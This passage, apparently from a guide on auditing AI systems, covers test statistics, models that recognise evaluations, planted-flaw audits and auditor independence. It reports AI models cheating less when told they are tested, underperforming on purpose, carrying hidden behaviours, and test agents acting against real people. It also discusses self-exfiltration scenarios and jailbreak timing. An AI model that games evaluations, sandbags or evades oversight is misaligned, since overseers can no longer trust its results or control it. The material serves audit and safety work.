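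Several of the models the testers used for comparison scored zero on a scenario about copying themselves out of the company's control. The testers found no reasoning about copying in the transcripts, because these models had failed to infer that a shutdown would interrupt their work. A model that makes this inference might behave differently, so the zero is poor evidence of how a successor would behave.

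### Testing the safeguards

The time an attacker needs to get past a safeguard is often more informative than the share of attacks it stops. Ordinary faults occur more or less by chance, but an attacker can keep trying and then reuse whatever works. A filter that stops 999 of 1,000 attempts gives little protection if the one that gets through works every time and somebody publishes it.

UK AISI's testers record how long they take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said this time had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable. Needing several hours of expert work would deter a casual user, but not a criminal group that could work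 on it for a month.

An auditor should also test how quickly the developer notices misuse and closes the account once a safeguard has failed.

### Inspecting the company around the model

Auditors also examine how the company protects its models, uses them internally, handles incidents and decides on releases. Brundage and colleagues want audits to also cover harms that build up across many users, such as addiction to AI, which a test of single conversations would miss.

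| Area | What an auditor could do | A worrying finding |
|---|---|---|
| Security | List everyone who can copy the model's files, and ask why each person needs to | Former contractors still have access |
| Internal use | Compare the permissions of the company's own AI agents with the tasks they perform | An agent that writes reports can also change the monitoring software |
| Incident handling | Pick 20 past alerts and follow each one to its end | Staff closed half of them without an explanation |
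| Release decisions | Compare the date of the decision with the dates of the test results | Managers approved the release before the last tests had finished |

Testing organisations need the same scrutiny, because a dangerous-capability test can itself cause harm. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. An auditor could check whether each change was in place before the tests restarted.

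### What a clean test proves

Suppose auditors run 300 independent trials of a model and see no failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of a clean result is then (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

The true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. In a million uses, that would mean 10,000 failures. The rate could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials:

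| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Few auditors can run three million trials, so testing alone can seldom support a claim that a model fails less than once in a million uses. A single failure also raises the upper limit on the plausible failure rate, so one failure in 300 trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

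The trials must also be independent, which repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. If a model passed all 320 audits in the Beam report and each counted as a separate trial, the limit would be 0.9%. But if the 20 runs of a scenario always came out the same way, the auditors would have only 16 independent trials, and the limit would be 17%. The true limit would probably lie between the two.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports 72 test runs, three on each of 24 models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the researchers calculated their margin of error as if they had made only 24 runs.

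Even perfectly independent trials support conclusions only about uses that resemble them. If auditors test a model with 300 polite questions in good English, they learn little about how it responds to angry customers typing on their phones. Better sampling can correct that mismatch, but it is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### When a model recognises the test

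By late 2026, some models were considering in almost every run whether they were being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by UK AISI, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The institute published its research on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

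Suppose an auditor had 300 clean runs and discarded every one in which the model considered that it might be in a test. If the model considered this in 96% of the runs, only 12 would remain, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Discarding all those runs is too strict, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

For a narrower measure in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal workings, and a judge model counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The article mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in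 which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that the test results may be biased but can't correct for it.

Figures for how often different models suspect a test are hard to compare because testers ask different questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of UK AISI's testing incident, found that Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs while it worked. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it said the task was testing its alignment 45% of the time. The question may have suggested this answer, or the model may have suspected a test without writing that down.

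Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The study took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

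*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compares safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. These findings may be compatible with peralice's study, because the line peralice added told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which came close to revealing the test's purpose.

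An auditor therefore can't assume that a model behaves worse in use than in tests, or apply a standard correction. Comparing tests with samples of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more promising, but usually only the developer or its customers can see real use. Where this comparison isn't possible, the auditor should rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test, such as security controls and incident records. Sometimes the auditor should give no opinion. According to Ivanov, Apollo cited Opus 4.6's awareness of tests as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

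### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a flaw in a model and asking people or software to find it. Three recent experiments did this with language models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and had an AI investigator examine them. In a sandbagging game run by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those two.

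| Experiment | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | A person working with an automated auditing agent | Found all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the most useful extra tool, which tried many varied prompts | 58.0% of runs |
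| Taylor, Black and colleagues | 160 person-hours, with access to the models' internals but no permission to train them | Classified one model in five correctly |
| Taylor, Black and colleagues | Another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models | Two in five |

The audit with the perfect result had the easiest task, because nobody had trained its sabotaging models to hide their sabotage. In the sandbagging game, the other team was trying to fool the auditors, who missed one of the two underperforming models at first and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. They initially got one of five right, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to establish a general success rate, and accidental flaws may be easier to find than deliberately hidden ones.

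AuditBench's scoring was generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be correct. Every model had something to find, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might do better.

More access did not always help. Tools for inspecting the models' internals improved the results for some models but not others, and one tool reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. Some tools found useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. Giving auditors a model's weights may not make an audit more effective unless they know how to use them.

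Results are much better for narrow models. In the study of clinical prediction models, a language model that could only submit queries found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script found the flaw in all 24 models, though the researchers had designed it in a way that almost guaranteed this. The insurer's CV model is closer to these clinical models than to a general-purpose model, because it has one output and a limited set of inputs.

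Success rates on planted flaws may overstate how well auditors find faults that nobody expects. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model examined four very small networks and correctly reported the planted flaw in each, a rule that the network had failed to learn. All four networks also wrongly passed about a quarter of the requests in which a required structure was missing. The researchers hadn't planted this fault, and the language model did not report it.

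### What a company that buys its model can do

The insurer can't repeat most of these tests on its supplier's model, and it has no need to assess the risk of biological weapons. It does need to know how its own agent behaves. Davis and colleagues note that a company that builds on somebody else's model may be responsible for failures even though it has little control over the model. They recommend a rule from aviation, where engineers look for system-level faults with system-level tests. They also list common faults in the way that components work together, which the insurer could turn into tests:

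- **Poor sequencing.** A customer changes their policy during a chat. Does the agent answer from the old one?
- **Weak fail-safes.** The queue for human staff is full. Does the software hold a doubtful question, or let the agent answer it?
- **Missing warnings.** The document store fails to load. Does anybody receive an alert?
- **Unexpected inputs.** A customer sends a photograph of a damaged ceiling with no question. What does the agent do?

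The supplier might also withdraw the model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. The firm could appeal only through an online form. The insurer could switch its agent off for an hour on a quiet morning to test whether the call centre can cope without it.

Unlike most outside evaluators, the insurer can read real conversations. Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen answers about cover and find no errors. These answers were given to real customers, so the model can't have treated them as a test. But the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 400 of the 40,000 answers the agent gives in a year. By the insurer's own estimate, those errors would lose policyholders £60,000, twice the board's limit. To show with 95% confidence that losses are within the limit, reviewers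 would need to check about 600 answers and find no errors.

Random samples are unlikely to include rare events, such as a fraudster asking for another customer's claim file. To test for these, the insurer still needs staff or hired testers to attack a copy of the agent that uses invented customer records.

It has to ask the supplier about everything else, ideally before signing the contract:

| Question for the supplier | An answer that isn't good enough |
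|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and is it the one we will receive? | "All our models undergo extensive testing" |
| How many trials did you run, and how many did you discard? | A percentage with no number of trials |
| How often did the model seem to recognise a test, and did its behaviour change? | "Rarely", with no explanation of how anyone measured it |
| What did outside testers ask to see, and what did you refuse? | A list of the testers' names |
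| How long did skilled testers take to get round the safeguards? | "There are no known weaknesses" |
| How much notice will you give before you change or withdraw the model? | A link to a web page that the insurer has to check |

A small customer may get no answers beyond the published system card. It should then leave the supplier's safeguards out of the residual rating, as it would any other untested control. It can also rely less on those safeguards. For example, if the insurer's agent can open a claim but can't pay one, a failure inside the supplier's model can't send money to a fraudster.

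## Choosing the auditor and acting on the findings

The insurer's audit plan covers recruiters' habits, a statistical model, software permissions and how managers approve changes. Few people are competent to judge all of these, so the insurer will probably need more than one auditor.

### Who can judge what

| Reviewer | Well placed to judge | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validation team | Whether a model's design is sound and its scores are accurate | Whether managers act on the results |
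| Internal auditors | Whether staff follow a control and managers fix problems | Subtle faults inside a model |
| Accounting firm | Whether controls operated over several months | Risks for which nobody has written criteria |
| Certification body | Whether procedures meet a published standard | How a particular model behaves |
| Specialist evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research | Dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour and safeguards | Failures of management outside the agreed scope |
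| Government institute | Risks to national security | Problems at ordinary firms, which it seldom examines |
| Researchers and journalists without permission | Effects on the public that the company would rather not examine | Causes inside the company |

The insurer's internal auditors can check whether recruiters read applications. They need a statistician to check the CV model's scores and a penetration tester to check the customer-service agent's permissions.

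Specialist evaluators have the skills to test the most capable models, but they don't always claim to be auditors. METR, for example, describes its work with developers as evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments. Access to a model doesn't make up for a lack of skill. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important as well as access.

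People who audit a system without permission can choose their own questions and publish what they find. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county and compared them with later arrests. They concluded that the software that produced the scores was biased against black defendants. The company that sold it disputed this but could not stop them from publishing. Such work can carry legal risks, for example if a supplier's terms of service forbid testing. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to protect researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice.

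#### Checking the auditor's credentials

Buyers can't yet use accreditation to choose an evaluator of frontier models. The State of AI, a commentary site, notes that nobody accredits people who assess AI capabilities, and the White House Accord sets no qualifications either. The site argues that the lack of accreditation is a poor reason to wait, because the first firm to issue a SOC 2-style report wasn't accredited. Buyers refused to take sellers at their word, and the criteria and accreditation came later.

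Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might gain work from wider auditing, though an inspector of auditors would also make their work harder.

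The insurer can ask a prospective auditor for a past report with the client's name removed, and for the names of the people who will do the work. It can also ask about a finding that a client disputed, because an auditor whose findings have never been disputed may be checking very little.

### In-house, shared or outsourced internal audit

An organisation can employ its own internal auditors, share the work between its staff and outside specialists, or hire a firm to do nearly all of it. Gomez and colleagues compare the risks for frontier developers:

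| Risk | In-house | Shared | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders doubt the auditors' independence | Medium | Low | Low |
| The auditors lack necessary knowledge | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Confidential information leaks | Low | Medium | High |
| The arrangement is costly or inflexible | Medium | Low | Medium |

In-house auditors know the organisation and can follow a repair for months, but any who come from the teams they examine need a cooling-off period first. An outside firm can start quickly and has seen how other companies work, but it may not notice when staff don't follow a written procedure.

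The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the "low" for outsourcing seems too favourable. Gomez and colleagues themselves warn of conflicts of interest when a provider also sells consultancy or software. They cite surveys in which people trust external assurance more, but those surveys measured confidence in the auditors, which may be higher than the quality of their work justifies.

Sharing the work looks best in the table, though somebody has to decide who is responsible for each finding. It also lets a company keep its most sensitive evidence from outsiders, but they then have to rely more on what the company tells them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, so the review could be only as reliable as those answers.

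A company can change how it staffs internal audit as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a shared arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues recommend that frontier developers always employ their own head of internal audit, who can bring in specialists when needed. This would suit the insurer too. An outside firm that reports to the insurer's board as its internal auditor is still part of the insurer's system of control, so the insurer shouldn't describe the firm's work as an independent third-party audit.

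### Certificates for organisations and for agents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. It requires the organisation to assess AI risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct failures. The organisation must also choose controls from a reference list and justify any it leaves out. It decides which of its activities the management system covers.

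Certification starts with a two-stage audit. The certifier first reviews the documents and the organisation's readiness, then visits to see whether staff follow the procedures. If the certifier finds a major failure to meet the standard, the organisation has to correct it before receiving a certificate. The certifier returns every year and repeats the full assessment in the third year.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds requirements for AI, such as what auditors must know, to the general rules for certifying management systems. Those general rules forbid a certifier from advising its clients on designing the system it certifies. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check whether certifiers follow the rules. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark and read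 the scope on the certificate.

The certifier doesn't establish that any model is safe. Suppose the insurer has a fairness policy, assesses the CV model every year, records that it marks down applicants with employment gaps and sets a date for dealing with the problem. The insurer could satisfy the standard while the model continued to mark them down. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, and a certifier who visits for a few days will look at only some of the organisation's systems.

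AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for them. Assessors examine a company's controls and try to make its agent leak data, give harmful answers or misuse its tools. The tests are repeated every quarter. An accountant can add outside criteria such as these to a SOC 2 examination, so that a customer receives one report covering both security and the agent. A type 2 SOC 2 report is more useful than a type 1 report because it covers whether controls worked over a period, not just their design on one date.

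This is much closer to what the buyer of an agent needs to know than a certificate for a management system. But it applies only to the agent as the assessors tested it. If the insurer bought a certified agent, added its own policy wordings and let the agent open claims, the earlier tests would not cover those changes. The startup has a reason to care about real failures, because they lead to claims on its insurance, but it also has a reason to keep certification attractive to customers.

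### The terms that decide independence

An outside auditor can lose its independence through an ordinary contract. These terms might apply to an outside audit of the insurer's customer-service agent:

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The head of customer service picks the firm | The board's audit committee picks it |
| Payment | The last instalment depends on a "satisfactory" report | A fixed fee, due whatever the conclusion |
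| Other business | The firm helped to set up the agent | No related work for 12 months before or after |
| Scope | Managers supply the conversations to test | The auditors draw their own sample and can add questions |
| Access | "Reasonable access" | A list of named systems, logs and staff |
| Time | One week, whatever happens | An extension if evidence arrives late |
| Publication | Managers decide who reads the report | The board receives all of it, and the auditors can publish a summary |
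| Redaction | Anything "commercially sensitive" | Agreed categories, with every deletion marked |
| Dismissal | 30 days' notice without a reason | Only the audit committee can dismiss, and the auditors can tell the board why they think it did |

One weak term can undo several strong ones. The right to publish does little good if the managers choose the sample, and a fixed fee doesn't protect an auditor who hopes to win a larger consultancy contract next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry.

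The threat of dismissal can influence an auditor throughout the work, though it gets less attention than payment. When an American listed company changes its financial auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old auditor. No similar general duty applies when a company changes its AI auditor, so the insurer would have to write one into the contract.

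Personal relationships matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company they audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In a small field, banning all such ties might leave few qualified evaluators. Disclosure at least lets a company keep the people with the closest ties off a particular assessment.

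### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI do so on quite different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Length | "Ongoing", according to the pledge that preceded it | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
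| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records for each agreed question |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce takes none for the pilot, while OpenAI covers its computing costs |

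*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) compares METR's access with that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A reader of Accenture's findings would want to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

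The loss of the veto is a real change, but a review's publication date doesn't reliably show the terms under which it was done. METR published a review of another Anthropic risk assessment on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but had agreed to do the work earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They relied solely on the company's internal report. Readers know from the reviewers that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments led only to minor changes.

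Redaction can weaken outside review even when the audited company has no veto. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but they couldn't see it.

#### What OpenAI's assessors can and can't do

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and it and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

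Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also said that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

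Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This keeps rumours out of the report but gives the company some control over testimony against itself. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

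The four organisations have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but customers should not count it as an independent audit.

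#### Whether METR can act as a check

Gyges argued in September, before Anthropic published its terms, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

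METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This shows METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion when both sides agree the danger is low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic had to stop a valuable release.

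### Alternatives to payment by the auditee

Experiments in other industries suggest that payment can affect what auditors report. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits of AI developers. Several are possible:

| Who pays | How it could work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Charities and individuals fund a nonprofit evaluator | Money may run out, and donors have their own priorities |
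| All developers together | Each pays into a pool, and a separate body assigns the auditors | Somebody needs the power to make every developer pay |
| Government | A public institute tests models, or an agency hires auditors | Priorities change with politics |
| Customers or investors | Those who rely on a system share the cost | Each has a reason to let the others pay |
| Insurers | An insurer commissions an audit before it offers cover | It may ignore harm for which it would not have to pay |

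METR shows that the first model can work on a modest scale. It gets most of its money from donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It still uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses, so a developer could hinder its research by withdrawing that credit.

The insurer could try the fourth option. If 40 customers of its language-model supplier each paid £5,000, they could commission a £200,000 assessment that few of them would pay for alone. They would need the supplier's permission to see anything beyond its public service, but 40 customers would have more bargaining power than one. The insurer will probably have to pay for audits of its own systems. If so, the audit committee should agree a fixed fee for several years, so that managers can't punish a critical report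 by cutting the next year's payment.

### From the report to an agreed repair

A useful report sets out what the auditors examined, the level of assurance, their conclusions, their reasoning and their recommendations. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary or redacted version. Companies should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. Each draft should be kept so that it is possible to check whether the company influenced them.

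An audit report should state each limit of the audit next to the conclusion it affects. For example, if the logs go back only 30 days, the finding "We found no unauthorised access to claim files" applies only to that period.

Auditors usually build each finding from five parts. For the unread applications in New York, they would be:

- **Requirement.** A recruiter must read every application below the cut-off before rejecting it.
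- **What the auditors found.** New York recruiters had opened 31 of 100 sampled applications. The true share left unopened was probably between 59% and 78%.
- **Cause.** The recruiters were short of time, and the software let them confirm rejections in batches.
- **Consequence.** In most cases the model was in effect making the decision, which could penalise people with employment gaps.
- **Action.** The head of recruitment must make the control work by an agreed date.

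Auditors need to identify the cause of a problem as carefully as they measure its size. If the auditors had blamed carelessness, the firm might have sent everyone on a training course, and the recruiters would still have had just as many applications to review.

Grades tell managers what to fix first. The insurer's grades might be:

| Grade | Meaning | Deadline | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
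| Critical | People face serious harm now or within days | Contain it within 24 hours | Chair of the board, the same day |
| High | A control that supports a risk rating does not work | Interim protection in 7 days, repair in 90 | Audit committee, at its next meeting |
| Medium | A control works but has gaps | Six months | Head of the department |
| Low | Records are untidy or incomplete | Next review date | Risk owner |

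Managers then accept the finding and propose a fix, or explain in writing why they disagree. They shouldn't be able to lower its grade themselves. If they decide to leave a risk above the board's limit, the IIA's standards require the head of internal audit to raise it with senior management and, if that doesn't settle it, with the board.

Outside evaluators usually can't take a finding that far because they aren't in the company's chain of command, but they can publish a second opinion. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix on how its two versions differed. METR promised a further update if changes in Anthropic's public version affected its opinion.

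### The New York finding, from report to closure

Suppose the insurer's auditors rate the New York finding as high. After the software starts requiring a typed reason on 16 November 2026, the head of recruitment reports the work as complete. The auditors record the action as complete but keep the finding open, because nobody has yet seen the new control in use.

The firm also has to put things right for the people already affected. If New York rejects about 440 applicants a year, probably no human read roughly 300 of their applications. Recruiters from London review those applications, and the firm invites the capable applicants to apply again.

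In February 2027, the auditors sample 100 new rejections from each office. Recruiters have opened all 200 applications. In New York, however, 41 of the typed reasons are just "not suitable", and half the applications were open for less than eight seconds. The software works as designed, but recruiters there still aren't reading many of the applications.

The 90-day deadline has passed, so the head of internal audit takes the finding to the audit committee. The committee pays for two more recruiters in New York, and London staff check every New York rejection until the new recruiters start. The residual rating stays at high. The auditors and the head of recruitment agree in advance on two criteria for success. At least 95 of 100 reasons must refer to something in the application, and recruiters must put forward at least 18 of 20 test applications that the model scores below the cut-off. The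 test applications come from invented candidates who are well qualified but have employment gaps.

In June, 97 of the 100 reasons are specific, and recruiters rescue 19 of the 20 test candidates. The auditors close the finding but note that, with only 20 test applications, the true rescue rate could be as low as 75%.

The head of recruitment then returns the residual rating in the register to medium, records the June results and their date in the evidence field, and adds a trigger for a review if the New York team loses a recruiter. The test applications become a quarterly check. The rating remains provisional because the audit of the CV model's scores, due later in the year, may show that the model is rejecting too many capable people for recruiters to catch.

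#### Closing a finding on paper

The insurer could have closed this finding in November, using a release note from the software team as evidence, or in February, by counting only opened applications. Either way, the register would have shown a medium risk while recruiters in New York rejected people after barely looking at their applications.

Managers have other ways to make a finding disappear, sometimes without meaning to:

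| What managers do | Why the problem may remain | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the policy so that recruiters need to read only a sample | Staff now comply, but applicants are no better off | Whether the risk rating still holds under the new policy |
| Move the finding into a larger improvement project | The original deadline vanishes | Whether the finding keeps its number and first date |
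| Extend the deadline again and again | The finding is never overdue | How many days have passed since the first report |
| Formally accept the risk | Nothing changes except the paperwork | Whether that person had the authority, and whether the law allows it |

Boards often see a chart of the number of open and closed findings, which rewards managers for closing them. The insurer's audit committee should also ask how many closed findings the auditors retested. If managers closed 40 findings last year, and the auditors retested ten at random and found that three of the problems had returned, the committee should expect about nine of the other 30 to have returned too.

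## How much assurance internal audit gives

The insurer's board learned of the unread applications in New York because the auditors could open the log, knew what to look for and reported what they found. If any of these had been missing, the board would have received a clean report. How much assurance a clean report gives therefore depends on how likely the auditors are to have access to the evidence, recognise a problem and report it when one exists.

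### Seeing, recognising and reporting a defect

Suppose 20% of the AI systems in an industry have a serious defect. An internal auditor and an outside auditor each examine them. With invented figures, their chances might be:

| | Internal auditor | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the evidence of a defect | 90% | 50% |
| Recognises the defect after seeing the evidence | 70% | 80% |
| Reports the defect after recognising it | 60% | 90% |
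| Share of defects reported | 38% | 36% |
| Chance of a defect after a clean report | 13.5% | 13.8% |

The share of defects an auditor reports is the chance that they see the relevant evidence, multiplied by the chance that they recognise the defect and the chance that they then report it. For the internal auditor, this is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378. The outside auditor is more likely to report a defect they recognise, but sees only half of the evidence.

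If *d* is the share of systems with a defect and *r* is the share of defects that an auditor reports, and if the auditor never raises a false alarm, then:

chance of a defect after a clean report = *d*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)]

Out of 1,000 systems, 200 have a defect. The internal auditor reports 76 of these and gives clean reports to the other 124 and to the 800 sound systems. So 124 of the 924 clean reports are wrong, which means a clean report lowers the chance of a defect only a little, from 20% to 13.4%.

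With these figures, the insurer would gain more from making it safe to report bad news than from hiring better statisticians. If the internal auditor reported 90% of recognised defects instead of 60%, the chance of a defect after a clean report would fall to 9.8%. Training that raised recognition from 70% to 90% would reduce it only to 11.4%.

#### Two clean reports

If both auditors give a system a clean report, the chance that it has a defect is about 9%. This assumes that their misses are independent, meaning that the outside auditor is no more likely to miss a defect the internal auditor missed than one the internal auditor found.

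This assumption often fails because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are obvious and half are subtle. The internal auditor reports 70% of the obvious ones and 5.6% of the subtle ones, and the outside auditor reports 66% and 6%. Their overall rates are the same as before, but the chance of a defect after two clean reports is now 11%, because both auditors tend to miss the same defects.

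Auditors can also create the problem themselves. If the outside firm tests a sample that the internal auditors chose, or relies on a log that records the wrong thing, it will repeat the internal auditors' mistakes. If it only reads their report and agrees with it, the chance stays at 13.5%, however well known the firm is.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett points out that non-executive board members work part-time and depend on managers for information. A chief risk officer tells them how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that account. Without internal auditors, the insurer's board would have had only the head of recruitment's judgement that the employment-gap risk was medium.

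Access is the strongest argument for internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, in-house auditors can examine very sensitive material without moving it outside the company's secure systems. An auditor who has spent three years at the insurer may also know that it recruits heavily in New York every January, and so sample that month.

Internal auditors can also observe managers as they make a decision. Frontier developers have promised in their safety frameworks to pause work on a model if their safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that internal auditors attend meetings, conduct interviews and read documents to find out whether staff are treating the process as a formality. An auditor who only reads the minutes may learn that the team discussed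 a worrying test result, but not that the one person who objected gave up after an hour.

An internal audit can come early enough to change the system. Raji, Smart and colleagues argued this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) and set out an audit process for companies to follow before releasing an AI system. They illustrated it with invented clients, including one that wanted photo booths that detect smiles, so the paper showed how such an audit could work but did not test whether it does. Verma and colleagues add that when an external audit follows release, repairs may come late and harm may spread in the meantime.

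Schuett's last argument is that internal auditors could be a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who believed a model was dangerous might fear retaliation from the head of research, but be unwilling to give secret information to a journalist. Internal auditors could take the concern to the board while keeping it inside the company. Handling such concerns is not part of their usual role, and it would work only if staff trusted the auditors to protect them.

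#### Friction and scarce skills

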